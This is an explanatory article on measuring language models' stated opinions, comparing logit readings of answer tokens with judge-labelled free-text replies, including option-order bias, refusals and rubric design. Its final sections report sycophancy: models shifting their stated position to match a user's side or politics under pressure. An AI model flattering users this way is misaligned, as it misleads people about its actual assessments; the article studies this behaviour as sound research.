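# Measuring language models' stated positions from logits and from free text

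## Two ways of asking a model where it stands

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes take a side when they answer questions about abortion, gun control and immigration. A model's stated position is the position its output expresses, regardless of what, if anything, lies behind that output. Researchers measure it in two main ways. They can give the model a survey question with lettered answers and look up the probability it assigns to each letter, without letting it write anything. Or they can ask an open question, let the model write a reply, and have a person or, often, a second language model classify which side the reply takes.

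The *subject model* is the model whose position the researcher wants to measure. An *item* is a question or statement she puts to it, and a *stance* is the position a response expresses on an item, such as support, neutral or oppose, or a score from 1 to 5. She gets a *logit reading* by looking up the probabilities the subject model assigns to the permitted answers, and a *free-text reading* by having a second model, the *judge*, classify text the subject model writes freely.

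### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters such as the letter "A" or the digit "4". In one *forward pass*, a single run of the text so far through the network, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. This score is the token's *logit*. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the *softmax* function turns the whole set into probabilities that sum to one:

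$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "A" exceeds that of "B" by 1, "A" is about 2.7 times as probable as "B"; if the difference is 3, "A" is about 20 times as probable.

To write text, the software *samples* one token, meaning it draws the token at random according to these probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and runs the next forward pass on the result, repeating this until the reply is complete. *Temperature* is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the more likely tokens. At 0, by convention, the software always takes the most likely token. At any temperature above 0, the same prompt can produce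 different replies, and sometimes opposite ones.

Developers first train a *base model*, which only predicts how a text continues. *Instruction tuning*, used loosely here for all the later training on example conversations and human ratings, turns it into an assistant that answers requests. That training also teaches many models *refusal*, which means declining to answer, often with the explanation that an AI has no personal opinions. Both behaviors interfere with a logit reading, because a reply that opens with "Sure" or an apology has a first token that doesn't answer the question. Wang, Ma and colleagues measured this problem in *My Answer is C* (2024).

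### One item, read both ways

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, give an example of what each procedure returns. They use a question from a cross-national survey about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. A fourth option is "Depends on the situation". The model tested was an instruction-tuned chat model from Anthropic.

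For the logit reading, the researchers gave the model the question, the four lettered options, and the beginning of an answer they had written for it, ending at "my answer would be (". The natural next token after an open bracket is a letter. The model assigned a probability of 67.3% to "Depends on the situation" and 0.8% to "Morally unacceptable", leaving about 32% for the other two options together. About 31% of the Americans and Russians in the survey had chosen "Morally unacceptable". The logit reading consists only of the model's probabilities, without reasons or qualifications, and researchers can compare it directly with the human percentages.

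The same researchers also had the model answer in free text. Its reply began with the letter D and the words "Depends on the situation". The reply continued with a statement that, as an AI system, the model does not make moral judgments or hold personal beliefs on such matters, and an explanation that the answer will vary with the people involved and the context.

This reply could defensibly be given any of three labels. Software that looks for the letter will record "depends". Durmus and colleagues describe the output as declining to make a moral judgment, which is closer to a refusal. Someone sorting replies into support, neutral and oppose would probably choose neutral. The researcher has to set rules for choosing among these labels before anyone starts labelling.

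This reply is also easier to classify than most, because the prompt still listed the options, so the model opened with one. In a full free-text reading, the researcher leaves the options out, and the judge must classify the answer from the paragraph alone.

### Where the two practices came from

The logit method comes from exams. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. They ended each GPT-3 prompt with "Answer:" and took whichever of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" had the highest probability as the model's answer. They did this because a letter can be marked right or wrong, while generated text is hard to evaluate and has no standard metric.

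In 2023 two groups applied this technique to opinion surveys. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's recurring survey of US adults. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs in the layout that exam benchmarks use. Because an opinion question has no correct answer, they kept the full distribution over the options, rescaled to sum to one, and measured its distance from the distribution of human answers. They handled "Refused" separately, since it has no place on a scale that runs from "A great deal" to "Not at all".

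One of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, on questions that divide people. Recording only the most probable option would have shown that the model agrees with the majority of liberals and moderates. The full distribution also showed that it gave almost no probability to minority views within those groups. Santurkar and colleagues use the word "opinions" for brevity, and take a model's opinions to reflect the people who shaped it, not views of its own.

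The second dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, extended the comparison beyond the United States. Durmus and colleagues assembled 2,556 questions (2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey) and compared a single Anthropic model's answer probabilities with respondents' answers in each country. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues, too, preferred multiple choice because it permits objective scoring.

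Survey researchers faced the same trade-off with people long before. According to Santurkar and colleagues, survey designers write closed questions because open answers are difficult to analyse, and Pew often pilots a question in open form first, then uses the answers people give as the options. Neither dataset repeats that pilot for language models. The options in OpinionQA cover what Americans tend to say but may not cover what a chatbot tends to say. A reply that lays out both sides and disclaims any view fits "Refused" at best, and only on items that offer it.

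The free-text method grew out of doubts about multiple-choice surveys. Santurkar and colleagues had left open whether the leanings they measured through multiple choice would also appear in dialogue. A year later, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues argued more bluntly that real users do not typically ask chatbots survey questions. They had models write opinion pieces and used GPT-4 to classify the stance.

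Some studies now take both readings of the same models. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) takes the logit reading by applying a softmax to the log probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5", the points of an agreement scale. For the free-text reading, it samples five open replies from each model at a temperature of 0.6, and GPT-4.1 sorts each reply into one of five categories. The study compares the two formats on six models, including DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, because their log probabilities were available.

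### Why a researcher wants both

Reading a position from the logits takes one forward pass per item, while a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 passes and then needs a judge to read it. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from language models and found that procedures with long open-ended output were orders of magnitude less computationally efficient. Over a few thousand items, ten orderings of the options and a dozen models, this difference determines what a small research group can run.

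Measuring a position from logits is also repeatable. It involves no sampling, so the same prompt to the same model returns the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences between runs on some hardware. Any larger change comes from a change in the prompt or the model.

The logit reading also measures degree. A model that gives 51% to "Agree" and one that gives 99% would often produce the same word if asked once, but their probabilities show the difference. Repeated sampling can also show it, but takes many samples. For models without released log probabilities, the human-rights study uses ten samples at temperature 1 instead. An option with a probability of 0.8%, like "Morally unacceptable" in the earlier example, would be missing from ten samples about 92% of the time.

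Many companies that serve models return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, which limits what researchers can measure. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues could get the top 100 from OpenAI and the top 10 from AI21 Labs. Ahnert and colleagues report that by 2025 OpenAI's interface returned the top 20. If an answer letter is not among the returned tokens, researchers have to estimate its probability or do without it.

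Free text resembles how people use these systems. Someone who asks a chatbot about rent control gets paragraphs, with a selection of arguments and a tone, and any influence on that person comes from those paragraphs. Free text also allows positions that no option list anticipated, such as support for a policy under one condition. A researcher worried about political influence on users has little reason to care about the probability of the letter "B" unless it helps predict what the paragraphs contain. The reason to compare the two readings is to find out whether it does.

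### Four things that change together

Going from a logit reading to a free-text reading looks like one change of method. It is four:

1. **What the researcher reads.** In a logit reading it is a set of probabilities, in a free-text reading a piece of text that the model happened to produce on that run.
2. **Whether the prompt imposes options.** A logit reading needs a fixed list of answers. A free-text prompt gives none, so the model can hedge, add conditions or change the subject.
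3. **Whether the model writes before it commits.** The answer letter comes first in a logit reading. In free text the model may go through several arguments before it reaches a position, and each sentence it has written becomes part of the input for the next.
4. **Who scores the answer.** Arithmetic turns probabilities into a stance. Text needs a reader, and a judge model brings its own errors and leanings.

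If the two readings of an item disagree, any of the four may be responsible, alone or in combination, and the disagreement itself does not tell which. Procedures in between the two help here, since they change fewer things at a time. The most common is a *forced choice*, in which the model generates an answer but must pick one of the listed options. Ahnert and colleagues sort their eight procedures by features close to these four, such as whether a procedure uses token probabilities, restricts the vocabulary or lets the model produce open output first. Their purpose was different, to simulate the answers of human respondents, but the sorting carries over. Four procedures are enough to show the steps:

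| Procedure | What the researcher reads | Options in the prompt | Writing before the answer | Who or what assigns the stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit reading | Probabilities of answer tokens | Yes | No | Arithmetic |
| Forced choice | Generated option | Yes | No | Matching against the list |
| Forced choice after written reasoning | Generated option | Yes | Yes | Matching against the list |
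| Free-text reading | Generated prose | No | Yes | Judge |

Neighbouring rows at the top of the table differ little. A forced choice differs from a logit reading mainly in that the researcher sees one sampled answer instead of the probabilities of the options. Asking the model to write out its reasoning first changes only one more thing. The last step is larger because it removes the options and adds a judge at the same time.

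The model that judges a reply can be the same one that wrote it, as in the open-ended procedures that Ahnert and colleagues tested. Reasoning models produce working text before they answer under every procedure, so Ahnert and colleagues took the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning. This still gives probabilities over fixed options, but it takes far more computation than one forward pass, and the probabilities can change from run to run if the software samples the reasoning.

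## Taking a position from answer-token probabilities

The arithmetic of a logit reading is short. Most of the decisions that affect the result come before it, in the wording of the prompt and the choice of tokens to look up. For one item the procedure has eight steps:

1. Write the prompt, with the question, the labelled options and an instruction to reply with the label alone. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, had to ask for "a single letter", because under a looser instruction the models tended to repeat the option's text.
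2. Choose the answer tokens. Check in the model's *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, that each label is one token.
3. Run a forward pass and read the logits at the *answer position*, the point in the reply where the label should come.
4. Convert the logits into probabilities and add up the spelling variants of each label, such as "B", "b" and "B" with a space in front.
5. Add the options together and record the total. This is the *valid mass*, the probability the model gives to all the permitted answers.
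6. Divide each option's probability by the valid mass, so that the options sum to one.
7. Take the most probable option as the stance. On an ordered scale, also compute the expected score by multiplying each score by its probability and summing.
8. Repeat with the options in another order, match the results to the original meanings, and average.

In symbols, let $T_i$ be the set of tokens that count as option $i$, and $z_v$ the logit of token $v$. Steps 4 to 6 are then

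$$q_i = \sum_{t \in T_i} \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}, \qquad V = \sum_i q_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{q_i}{V}$$

where $V$ is the valid mass and $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. With one token per option, $p_i$ is the same as a softmax over the answer tokens alone:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{options}} e^{z_j}}$$

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula in this second form. This form needs only a few logits, but it doesn't give $V$, so a researcher who uses it alone can't tell whether the permitted answers held 98% of the probability or 2%.

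### A worked item

In an invented example, a model rates the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researcher reads the answer-token probabilities once with this scale and once with the scale reversed, so that 1 means strongly agree. The table lists both results by the meaning of each answer rather than its number.

| Meaning | Original order, raw | Rescaled | Reversed order, raw | Rescaled | Average |
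|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Disagree | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Neutral | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Agree | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Strongly agree | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Valid mass | 0.60 | | 0.60 | | |
| Expected score | | 3.33 | | 2.77 | 3.05 |

With the answer options in their original order, the most probable answer is 4 ("agree") and the expected score is 3.33, above neutral. With the order reversed, the expected score is 2.77, below neutral. The average of the two scores is 3.05, close to neutral, so the apparent agreement came from the order of the options.

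This happened because the model favoured the digit "4" in both orders. "4" was 3.5 times as probable as "2" when it meant "agree", and still twice as probable when it meant "disagree". If the preference for "4" multiplies the odds by the same factor in both orders, that factor is $\sqrt{3.5 \times 2}$, about 2.6, while the content favours agreement by only $\sqrt{3.5 / 2}$, about 1.3 to 1.

An average near 3 can also come from a model whose answers don't depend on the content. If it put all its probability on "4" in both orders, the two scores would be 4 and 2, and their average would be a neutral 3. Reports should therefore give the difference between orders along with the mean.

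The options on an ordered scale can sensibly be listed in two ways, forward or reversed. Four unordered options can be listed in 24 ways, but four rotations are enough to put each option in each position once.

### Scoring a whole answer

Some answers don't fit into one token. Shen and colleagues also describe a method that scores the full string, for example "A. Strongly agree", by its *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is per token under the model. For an answer of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

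$$\text{PPL}_i = \left( \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(w_k \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}) \right)^{-1/n}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\text{PPL}_i^{-1}}{\sum_j \text{PPL}_j^{-1}}$$

The inverse perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For a one-token answer, it equals that token's probability, so the two methods agree. The string method also works on base models, because it doesn't require them to follow instructions.

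Taking the geometric mean over an answer's tokens flattens the distribution when answers are longer. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.1, and each is followed by four tokens that the model is certain to copy from the prompt. The first-token formula gives A 86% and B 14%. The geometric means over five tokens are 0.90 and 0.63, which rescale to 59% and 41%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks, and the amount of flattening varies with the length of the options. A 59% from one method is therefore not comparable to a 59% from the other.

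### Wrong or missing answer tokens

In the worked item, 40% of the probability went to tokens outside the scale. The most likely of these usually show why. "I" or "As" suggests a disclaimer, and "Sure" suggests a preamble. Sometimes the researcher is reading the probabilities too early in the response. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that Llama 2 chat models always opened with a space token and Gemma mostly opened by repeating the word "Answer:", so they used the second and third token for these models.

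Rescaling hides low valid mass. So does the restricted-vocabulary variant that Ahnert and colleagues tested, in which the software blocks every token except the permitted ones, so the model always gives a valid answer. It is better to keep items with low valid mass and report the valid mass of each than to drop them, since a model is most likely to disclaim or refuse on the contested items that the researcher wants to study.

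Valid mass can also be too high. "A" is both a label and an English article, so part of its probability may belong to replies such as "A difficult question". Ahnert and colleagues count the token "Don" as a vote for Donald Trump, but "Don" can also begin "Don't know".

Labels in words bring another problem. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, had models rate health claims on a seven-point scale and read the probabilities at the point where the stance label begins. In both Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree" start with the same token, "Strongly", so one reading can't tell the two most opposed answers apart. Their repair takes a second step:

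$$P(\text{Strongly Agree}) = P(\text{Strongly}) \times P(\text{Agree} \mid \text{Strongly})$$

If "Strongly" has a probability of 0.40 and "Agree" follows it 90% of the time, "Strongly Agree" gets their product, 0.36. "Strongly Disagree" gets the other 0.04 if nothing else can follow "Strongly". The researcher then rescales the probabilities of all seven options to sum to one. The 90% figure has to come from a pass in which "Strongly" is already in the text. If the model wrote "Neutral" and the researcher reads the next position, she gets the probability of "Agree" after "Neutral" instead.

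Two options with identical probabilities, or a total above one before rescaling, are signs of an unseparated pair. Qi and Lerman may have missed one such pair, because their scale also contains "Somewhat Agree" and "Somewhat Disagree", and the protocol they describe separates only the "Strongly" pair. They report that the normalised entropy of the answers, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all seven are equal, had a floor of about 0.35. They attribute this to leftover probability on the other six labels. An even split between two of seven labels gives 0.356, so an unseparated pair could produce the same floor.

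Digits and letters usually avoid the problem. An exception is a scale from 0 to 10 when the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, because "10" then begins with the token for "1".

### Preferences for labels, positions and "yes"

*Option-order bias* is a change in the answer caused by the order or labels of the options rather than their content. In the worked item, it appears as a label that stays most probable whatever text is next to it. Reversing the scale reveals the bias but doesn't show whether the label or its position causes it, because the digit "4" also stays fourth in the list. To separate the two causes, Shen and colleagues reverse which label goes with which text and, separately, replace all the labels, for example changing letters to the digits 0 to 3. All three scoring methods they tested varied widely under changes of this kind.

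Wang, Hu and colleagues also added typos and swapped words in exam questions, but reordering the options disturbed first-token answers most in all four small open models they tested. In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied the wording and order of the answer scales for 1,235 opinion questions. Their base models favoured early options and sometimes flipped from one side of a question to the other. Instruction tuning cut the variance by about half. When the options were shuffled, removing their labels made the tuned models' answers more consistent. However, a researcher who removes the labels must read the answer from the option texts, and so again has to deal with options that share a first token.

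Running every order of the answer options takes a lot of compute when the list is long. PriDe, a correction that Wang, Hu and colleagues tested, instead estimates a model's preference for each label and removes it from the probabilities.

None of these repairs corrects a preference for "yes", because "yes" and "no" can't swap meanings. The researcher has to reverse the statement instead. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% when asked whether the city should allow something, and 60% when asked whether the city should forbid it. The two add up to well over 100%, which indicates the bias. Averaging 70% with 40%, the complement of the second figure, gives 55% support. Agreement scales also require reversing the statement, because reversing the scale leaves the statement unchanged. This method is sensitive to wording, since not everyone takes "forbid" and "not allow" to mean quite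 the same thing.

### Text before the answer

Researchers often add an example question and answer to show the model the format. If the example's answer is "C", the model can become more likely to answer "C" to the real questions, as Wang, Ma and colleagues observed in *My Answer is C*. Changing the example's letter exposes this bias because the model's answers shift toward the new letter. Shen and colleagues used an example on an unrelated topic, which keeps its content from influencing the model's stance but doesn't remove the bias toward its letter.

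A fixed answer prefix, like the "my answer would be (" that Durmus and colleagues used, is the stronger tool. It usually raises valid mass because the model can no longer open with a disclaimer. It also changes what is measured, from what the model would reply to which option it would pick once it has begun to pick one. The prefix that Shen and colleagues tested starts with "Certainly!", which also adds a willing tone. If valid mass is low without the prefix and high with it, the reading has left out refusals. If the stance changes too, the prefix has affected more than the format.

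Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much the text before an answer affects the probability of the answer's tokens. They used five open models and four sets of factual questions, for 20 settings in total. In each, they compared two signals of a model's confidence in its answer, the probability stated in words and the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They held the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they computed the token probabilities.

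The same answers had an average token score of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a guess and a probability. The chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757 on average, and it rose in all 20 settings. Stated confidence scored 0.702 on this measure in both contexts, so on average it ranked answers better than the token score did after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt. In 8 settings, the confidence intervals support a change in which signal ranked answers better. The change of context also moved the gap between the two signals in calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, by 0.287, about as much as the gap itself (0.304).

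Most of this came from replacing the plain question with a request for a short guess. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's turn to the start of the model's turn hardly mattered.

The effect is probably smaller for opinion items. When Kim and Kang offered lettered options, the ranking gap moved by only 0.043 on average, and which signal was better never changed. However, the calibration gap for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, moved by 0.148 and 0.343 on the two question sets. They did not test stances, but their advice still applies directly. They recommend publishing the full prompt with its chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), the place where the answer starts, and the rule for combining tokens.

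### Models that reason first

A reasoning model doesn't go from the question to the label in a single pass. One solution is to switch the reasoning off. Qi and Lerman did this for Qwen3.5-9B because they wanted its first response rather than the outcome of deliberation. Kim and Kang ran the same model this way and note that its template then opens the reply with an empty reasoning block. Researchers have to include that block, or they will read the probabilities at a token position the model doesn't normally reach. The result describes the model with reasoning off, which may not be how people use it.

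The other solution is to read the first token after the reasoning, as Ahnert and colleagues did. The single pass then covers only the last step. If the reasoning ends with "so I would choose 4", the digit "4" will have nearly all the probability, and the reading shows almost nothing about how close the choice was. The uncertainty lies in the reasoning, which could have gone another way. To recover it, the researcher samples $M$ pieces of reasoning $r_1, \dots, r_M$ and averages:

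$$p_i \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(i \mid \text{prompt}, r_m)$$

At that point the logit reading costs about as much as sampling answers, and it has a sampling error too.

### Which closed models show their probabilities

Researchers can read the probability of every token in the vocabulary when they use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They have only limited access to these probabilities for the newest closed models, which only their providers can run.

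OpenAI's current developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells users to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none", but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the company's strongest model, do not, so neither of those two can be measured from logits. Where log probabilities are available, the interface described in OpenAI's *Create a model response* returns one for each token the model writes and lists the most likely alternatives at that position. A log probability of −1.27 means a probability of 0.28.

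If an option falls outside OpenAI's top 20 tokens, researchers can still bound its probability, which can't exceed that of the twentieth token. If the twentieth token has a probability of 0.0003, they can record the option's probability as between 0 and 0.0003. The bound applies to each spelling variant separately.

Documented access can also fail in practice. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned server errors when they asked for two or more alternatives, while GPT-5.1 returned five. One user later got 20 from GPT-5.4. These are users' own tests, but they are a good reason to run a few trial requests before planning a study around a model.

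Anthropic lets developers use requests written for OpenAI's interface with Claude. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that most unsupported settings are silently ignored, and the Chinese edition, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability setting among them. The request therefore succeeds but returns no probabilities. For Google's models, LangChain, a software library that connects to many providers, documents a setting for requesting the probabilities of the top 1 to 20 tokens at each step. A trial request can establish whether a particular Gemini model supports it.

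### Sampling short answers instead

When a model doesn't return log probabilities, the researcher can ask for the label alone many times and count the answers. If option $i$ comes up $n_i$ times in $N$ replies, its estimated probability is $n_i / N$. This is still a forced choice with the same options, so the same precautions about order, labels and prefixes apply.

Some replies contain no valid label. Shen and colleagues count each of these as split equally among all the options. This doesn't change the most common answer, but it pulls the expected score toward the middle of the scale, so a model that refuses half the time looks more neutral than one that answers. Reporting the share of valid replies separately avoids this distortion and estimates how often the model gives a permitted answer.

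To estimate the model's own probabilities from samples, the researcher needs a temperature of 1. Shen and colleagues calculate that an option with a 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of 1, the chance would be 59%. The lower temperature makes the option less likely to appear because, if there are two options, it cuts the option's probability from 10% to about 4%. For Claude 4.7 and later models, Anthropic's compatibility route returns an error for any temperature below 1. It also fixes top-p at 0.99, which normally discards the least likely tokens in the last 1% of probability. Very rare answers may then never appear, however many samples the researcher takes. Each request returns one reply, so a hundred samples take a hundred requests.

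The standard error of an estimated probability is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{N}}$$

For an option with a probability near 50%, the standard error of the estimate is 16 percentage points with ten samples and 5 with a hundred. In the worked item, the expected scores in the two orders differed by 0.57. With ten valid answers per order, the standard error of that difference is about 0.40, so the researcher could easily miss the order effect that explains the result. With a hundred per order, it falls to 0.13, but because only 60% of replies would be valid, she would need about 167 requests per order. Averages over several hundred items need far fewer samples per item because the random errors largely cancel. Option-order bias doesn't cancel if it pushes every item toward the same label.

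## Taking a position from free text with a judge model

The result of a free-text reading depends on what the researcher asks and on how the judge turns each reply into a label. For one item, she works in this order:

1. Word a prompt that states the issue and offers no options.
2. Fix the length of the replies and the number to sample.
3. Write a rubric that defines each label, using pilot replies to find the hard cases.
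4. Add a separate code for refusals and a rule for hedged replies.
5. Have the judge label every reply without seeing the subject model's name.
6. Have people label a sample of the same replies with the same rubric, and compare.
7. Average the labels, and report the refusals and the spread with the mean.

In the invented city example, the researcher asks "Should the city charge drivers to enter the centre?" and samples five replies. The judge scores them 3, 3, 4, 2 and 3 on the same scale from 1 to 5, so the mean is 3.0. A different choice at almost any of these steps could have changed the result.

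### Wording the open prompt

The wording of even an open prompt influences what sort of reply a model writes. Liu and Ren (2026) measured this influence in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*. They gave eight models 104 items, ranging from policy and aesthetics to textbook science, each in five wordings, and took one reply to each prompt. Two judge models from different families labeled every sentence as the writer's own stance, a report of facts or other people's views, or filler. A sentence counted only if both judges gave it the same label. The measure was the number of stance sentences divided by the total number of stance and report sentences.

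The share of answers that took a position was close to zero when the prompt asked what "mainstream academic or expert opinion" holds or asked the model to map out the range of existing opinions. With "What is your take?", the share was 0.27 to 0.48 in most models. These answers rarely used phrases such as "I think", so a search for first-person wording would have missed their positions. The share was highest when the prompt asked for the model's personal position "as an agent with your own views", and nearly as high when the user called the answer "fairly clear-cut" and asked the model to agree or disagree. Several models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took a position more often in response to this confident claim than to the request for their personal position.

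However, the confident user never says which answer is clear-cut. One model, GLM-5, disagreed that the issue was clear-cut, which is a stance on whether the question is settled. Some of the extra stance sentences may be of this kind. A researcher who reuses this wording should have the user assert one side of the item in one run and the opposite side in another.

The wording may also change which side a reply takes. One of the judges gave each reply an overall label, and Liu and Ren compared the labels across the three wordings that invite a stance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when labels match no more often than chance and 1 when they always match, ranged from 0.22 to 0.49. Some of the mismatch probably comes from items with no clear direction, such as "The functioning of democracy in the US today", for which "positive" could mean several things.

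The name used for a policy can also affect the position a model states. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Replacing a term such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" moved open replies toward the side that uses the replacement term, by 0.25 to 0.92 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model. Building one side's assumption into the question, as in "How does immigration depress wages…?", moved them by 0.70 to 2.21 points. "Congestion charge" and "tax on drivers" could have a similar effect on the invented item. It is safest to use the same plain statement in the logit and open prompts, and to run at least one other open wording to see how far the mean moves.

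### Length and number of replies

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues capped replies at 50 words. Liu and Ren asked for 80 to 150 words of plain prose without lists, because their judges worked sentence by sentence. A tight cap gives the judge less to misread but leaves little room for qualifications, so a model that would normally hedge may leave out the hedge or write only the hedge. Neither study varied the length to test this. If the aim is to learn what users read, replies should be about as long as the ones users get.

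One reply per prompt doesn't show how much a model's replies vary. In the five repeated runs in *Framing the Narrative*, the share of open prompts whose replies fell on both sides of neutral ranged from 0% to 17.4%, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. The five invented replies also include one on each side of neutral. Their mean is 3.0 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the standard error of the mean is 0.32. Twenty replies with the same standard deviation would halve the standard error.

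### A rubric for hedged replies

Suppose this is the first of the five replies:

> Charging drivers has cut traffic in several cities, and the money can pay for better buses. The charge also falls on people who have no other way to get to work, and shop owners in the centre often fear losing customers. A lot depends on the city. A charge can be a sensible policy where public transport is good and low earners get a discount.

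A careful coder could give this a 3, since it presents both sides and says that a lot depends on the city. Another could give it a 4, since it ends by describing a charge it would approve of. Both have read it correctly. They need a rule, and the researcher has to write one before the main run:

| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| 5 | The reply supports the charge without reservation |
| 4 | It supports the charge overall, with reservations or with conditions on how the city should run it |
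| 3 | It favours neither side, or makes the answer depend on something it leaves open |
| 2 | It opposes the charge overall, with reservations or exceptions |
| 1 | It opposes the charge without reservation |
| R | It declines to answer and does not discuss the arguments |

The reply gets a 3 because it makes having a charge at all conditional on good public transport, and leaves open whether this city meets that condition. The discount is a condition on how to run the charge, which fits a 4. If the reply had ended "The city should introduce a charge, with a discount for low earners", it would get a 4.

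Another researcher could reasonably count all conditional support as support. If the three replies scored 3 all ended like this one, her labels would be 4, 4, 4, 2 and 4, with a mean of 3.6. The same five texts would then make the model appear to agree mildly with the charge. Because the choice is partly arbitrary, the rule has to be equally strict about support and opposition. A researcher can check this by rewriting some replies to argue the opposite case in the same way and seeing whether a 4 becomes a 2.

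If a reply opens with "As an AI, I don't have opinions" but then recommends the charge, the judge should score the recommendation and record the disclaimer separately. It also helps if the judge quotes the words that support each label. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, require this quote and a reason of one or two sentences so that anyone can check a label against the text.

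### Refusals

Both of these rubrics separate refusals from balanced answers. Liu and Ren use "neutral" for a reply that deliberately presents several perspectives in balance and "no_stance" for one with no evaluative position. Nogueira and colleagues reserve "neutral" for replies that engage with both sides.

Scoring refusals as neutral answers pulls the mean toward the middle, as it does with sampled short answers. If a model gives two replies that score 5 and refuses three times, coding the refusals as 3 gives a mean of 3.8. Leaving them out gives a mean of 5.0, which the researcher should report together with the refusal rate of 60%.

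Leaving refusals out can distort a comparison when a model refuses more often in one condition than in another. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found this problem when they told models about the user's politics. They used multiple-choice questions, but the problem is the same in free text. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of first attempts when the user was conservative and 16.2% when the user was liberal. They resubmitted failed prompts up to five times. Among the answered prompts, the model's stance differed by 0.615 points between liberal and conservative users. Coding the remaining non-answers as neutral reduced this difference to 0.551. Replacing them with the most extreme answers possible in either direction gave bounds of −0.045 and 1.146, so the missing answers could in principle have reversed the difference.

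Resubmitting refused prompts recovers data but changes the sample. The recovered answers gave a difference of only 0.472. A study that retries refused prompts should report the refusal rate from the first attempt, as this one did.

### Several turns of pressure or debate

A model that disclaims at first may take a side when the user insists. To draw out such positions, Nogueira and colleagues had a second language model play the user for five turns with each of 13 models. In one version, the simulated user asked for the model's opinion and pressed harder each turn, eventually demanding that it pick a side. In the other, the simulated user argued about the topic and was not allowed to ask for an opinion. Both versions covered 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, each with an undecided user, a user in favour and a user against. A judge then labelled the model's last reply.

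Under this pressure, 96% of replies took a side by the fourth turn of direct questioning from an undecided user. The conversations with opposed users also show that a model's position often changed with the user's, which a single prompt can't reveal. Under direct questioning, the median model agreed with both the user in favour and the user against on 50% of topics. In debate this rose to 78.9%, about 1.6 times as many, although the paper's abstract describes the increase as two to three times. Kimi K2's rate fell from 31.6% to 23.7%.

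It is less clear what these last replies measure. Demanding that the model pick a side rules out a neutral answer, much as a forced choice does, so a model whose considered answer is "it depends" looks like one that was hiding an opinion. In debate, the judge checks whether the model concedes the user's arguments, but a model can grant that an argument is strong without accepting its conclusion. Direct questioning and debate also overlap, because users with a declared position argue for it in both.

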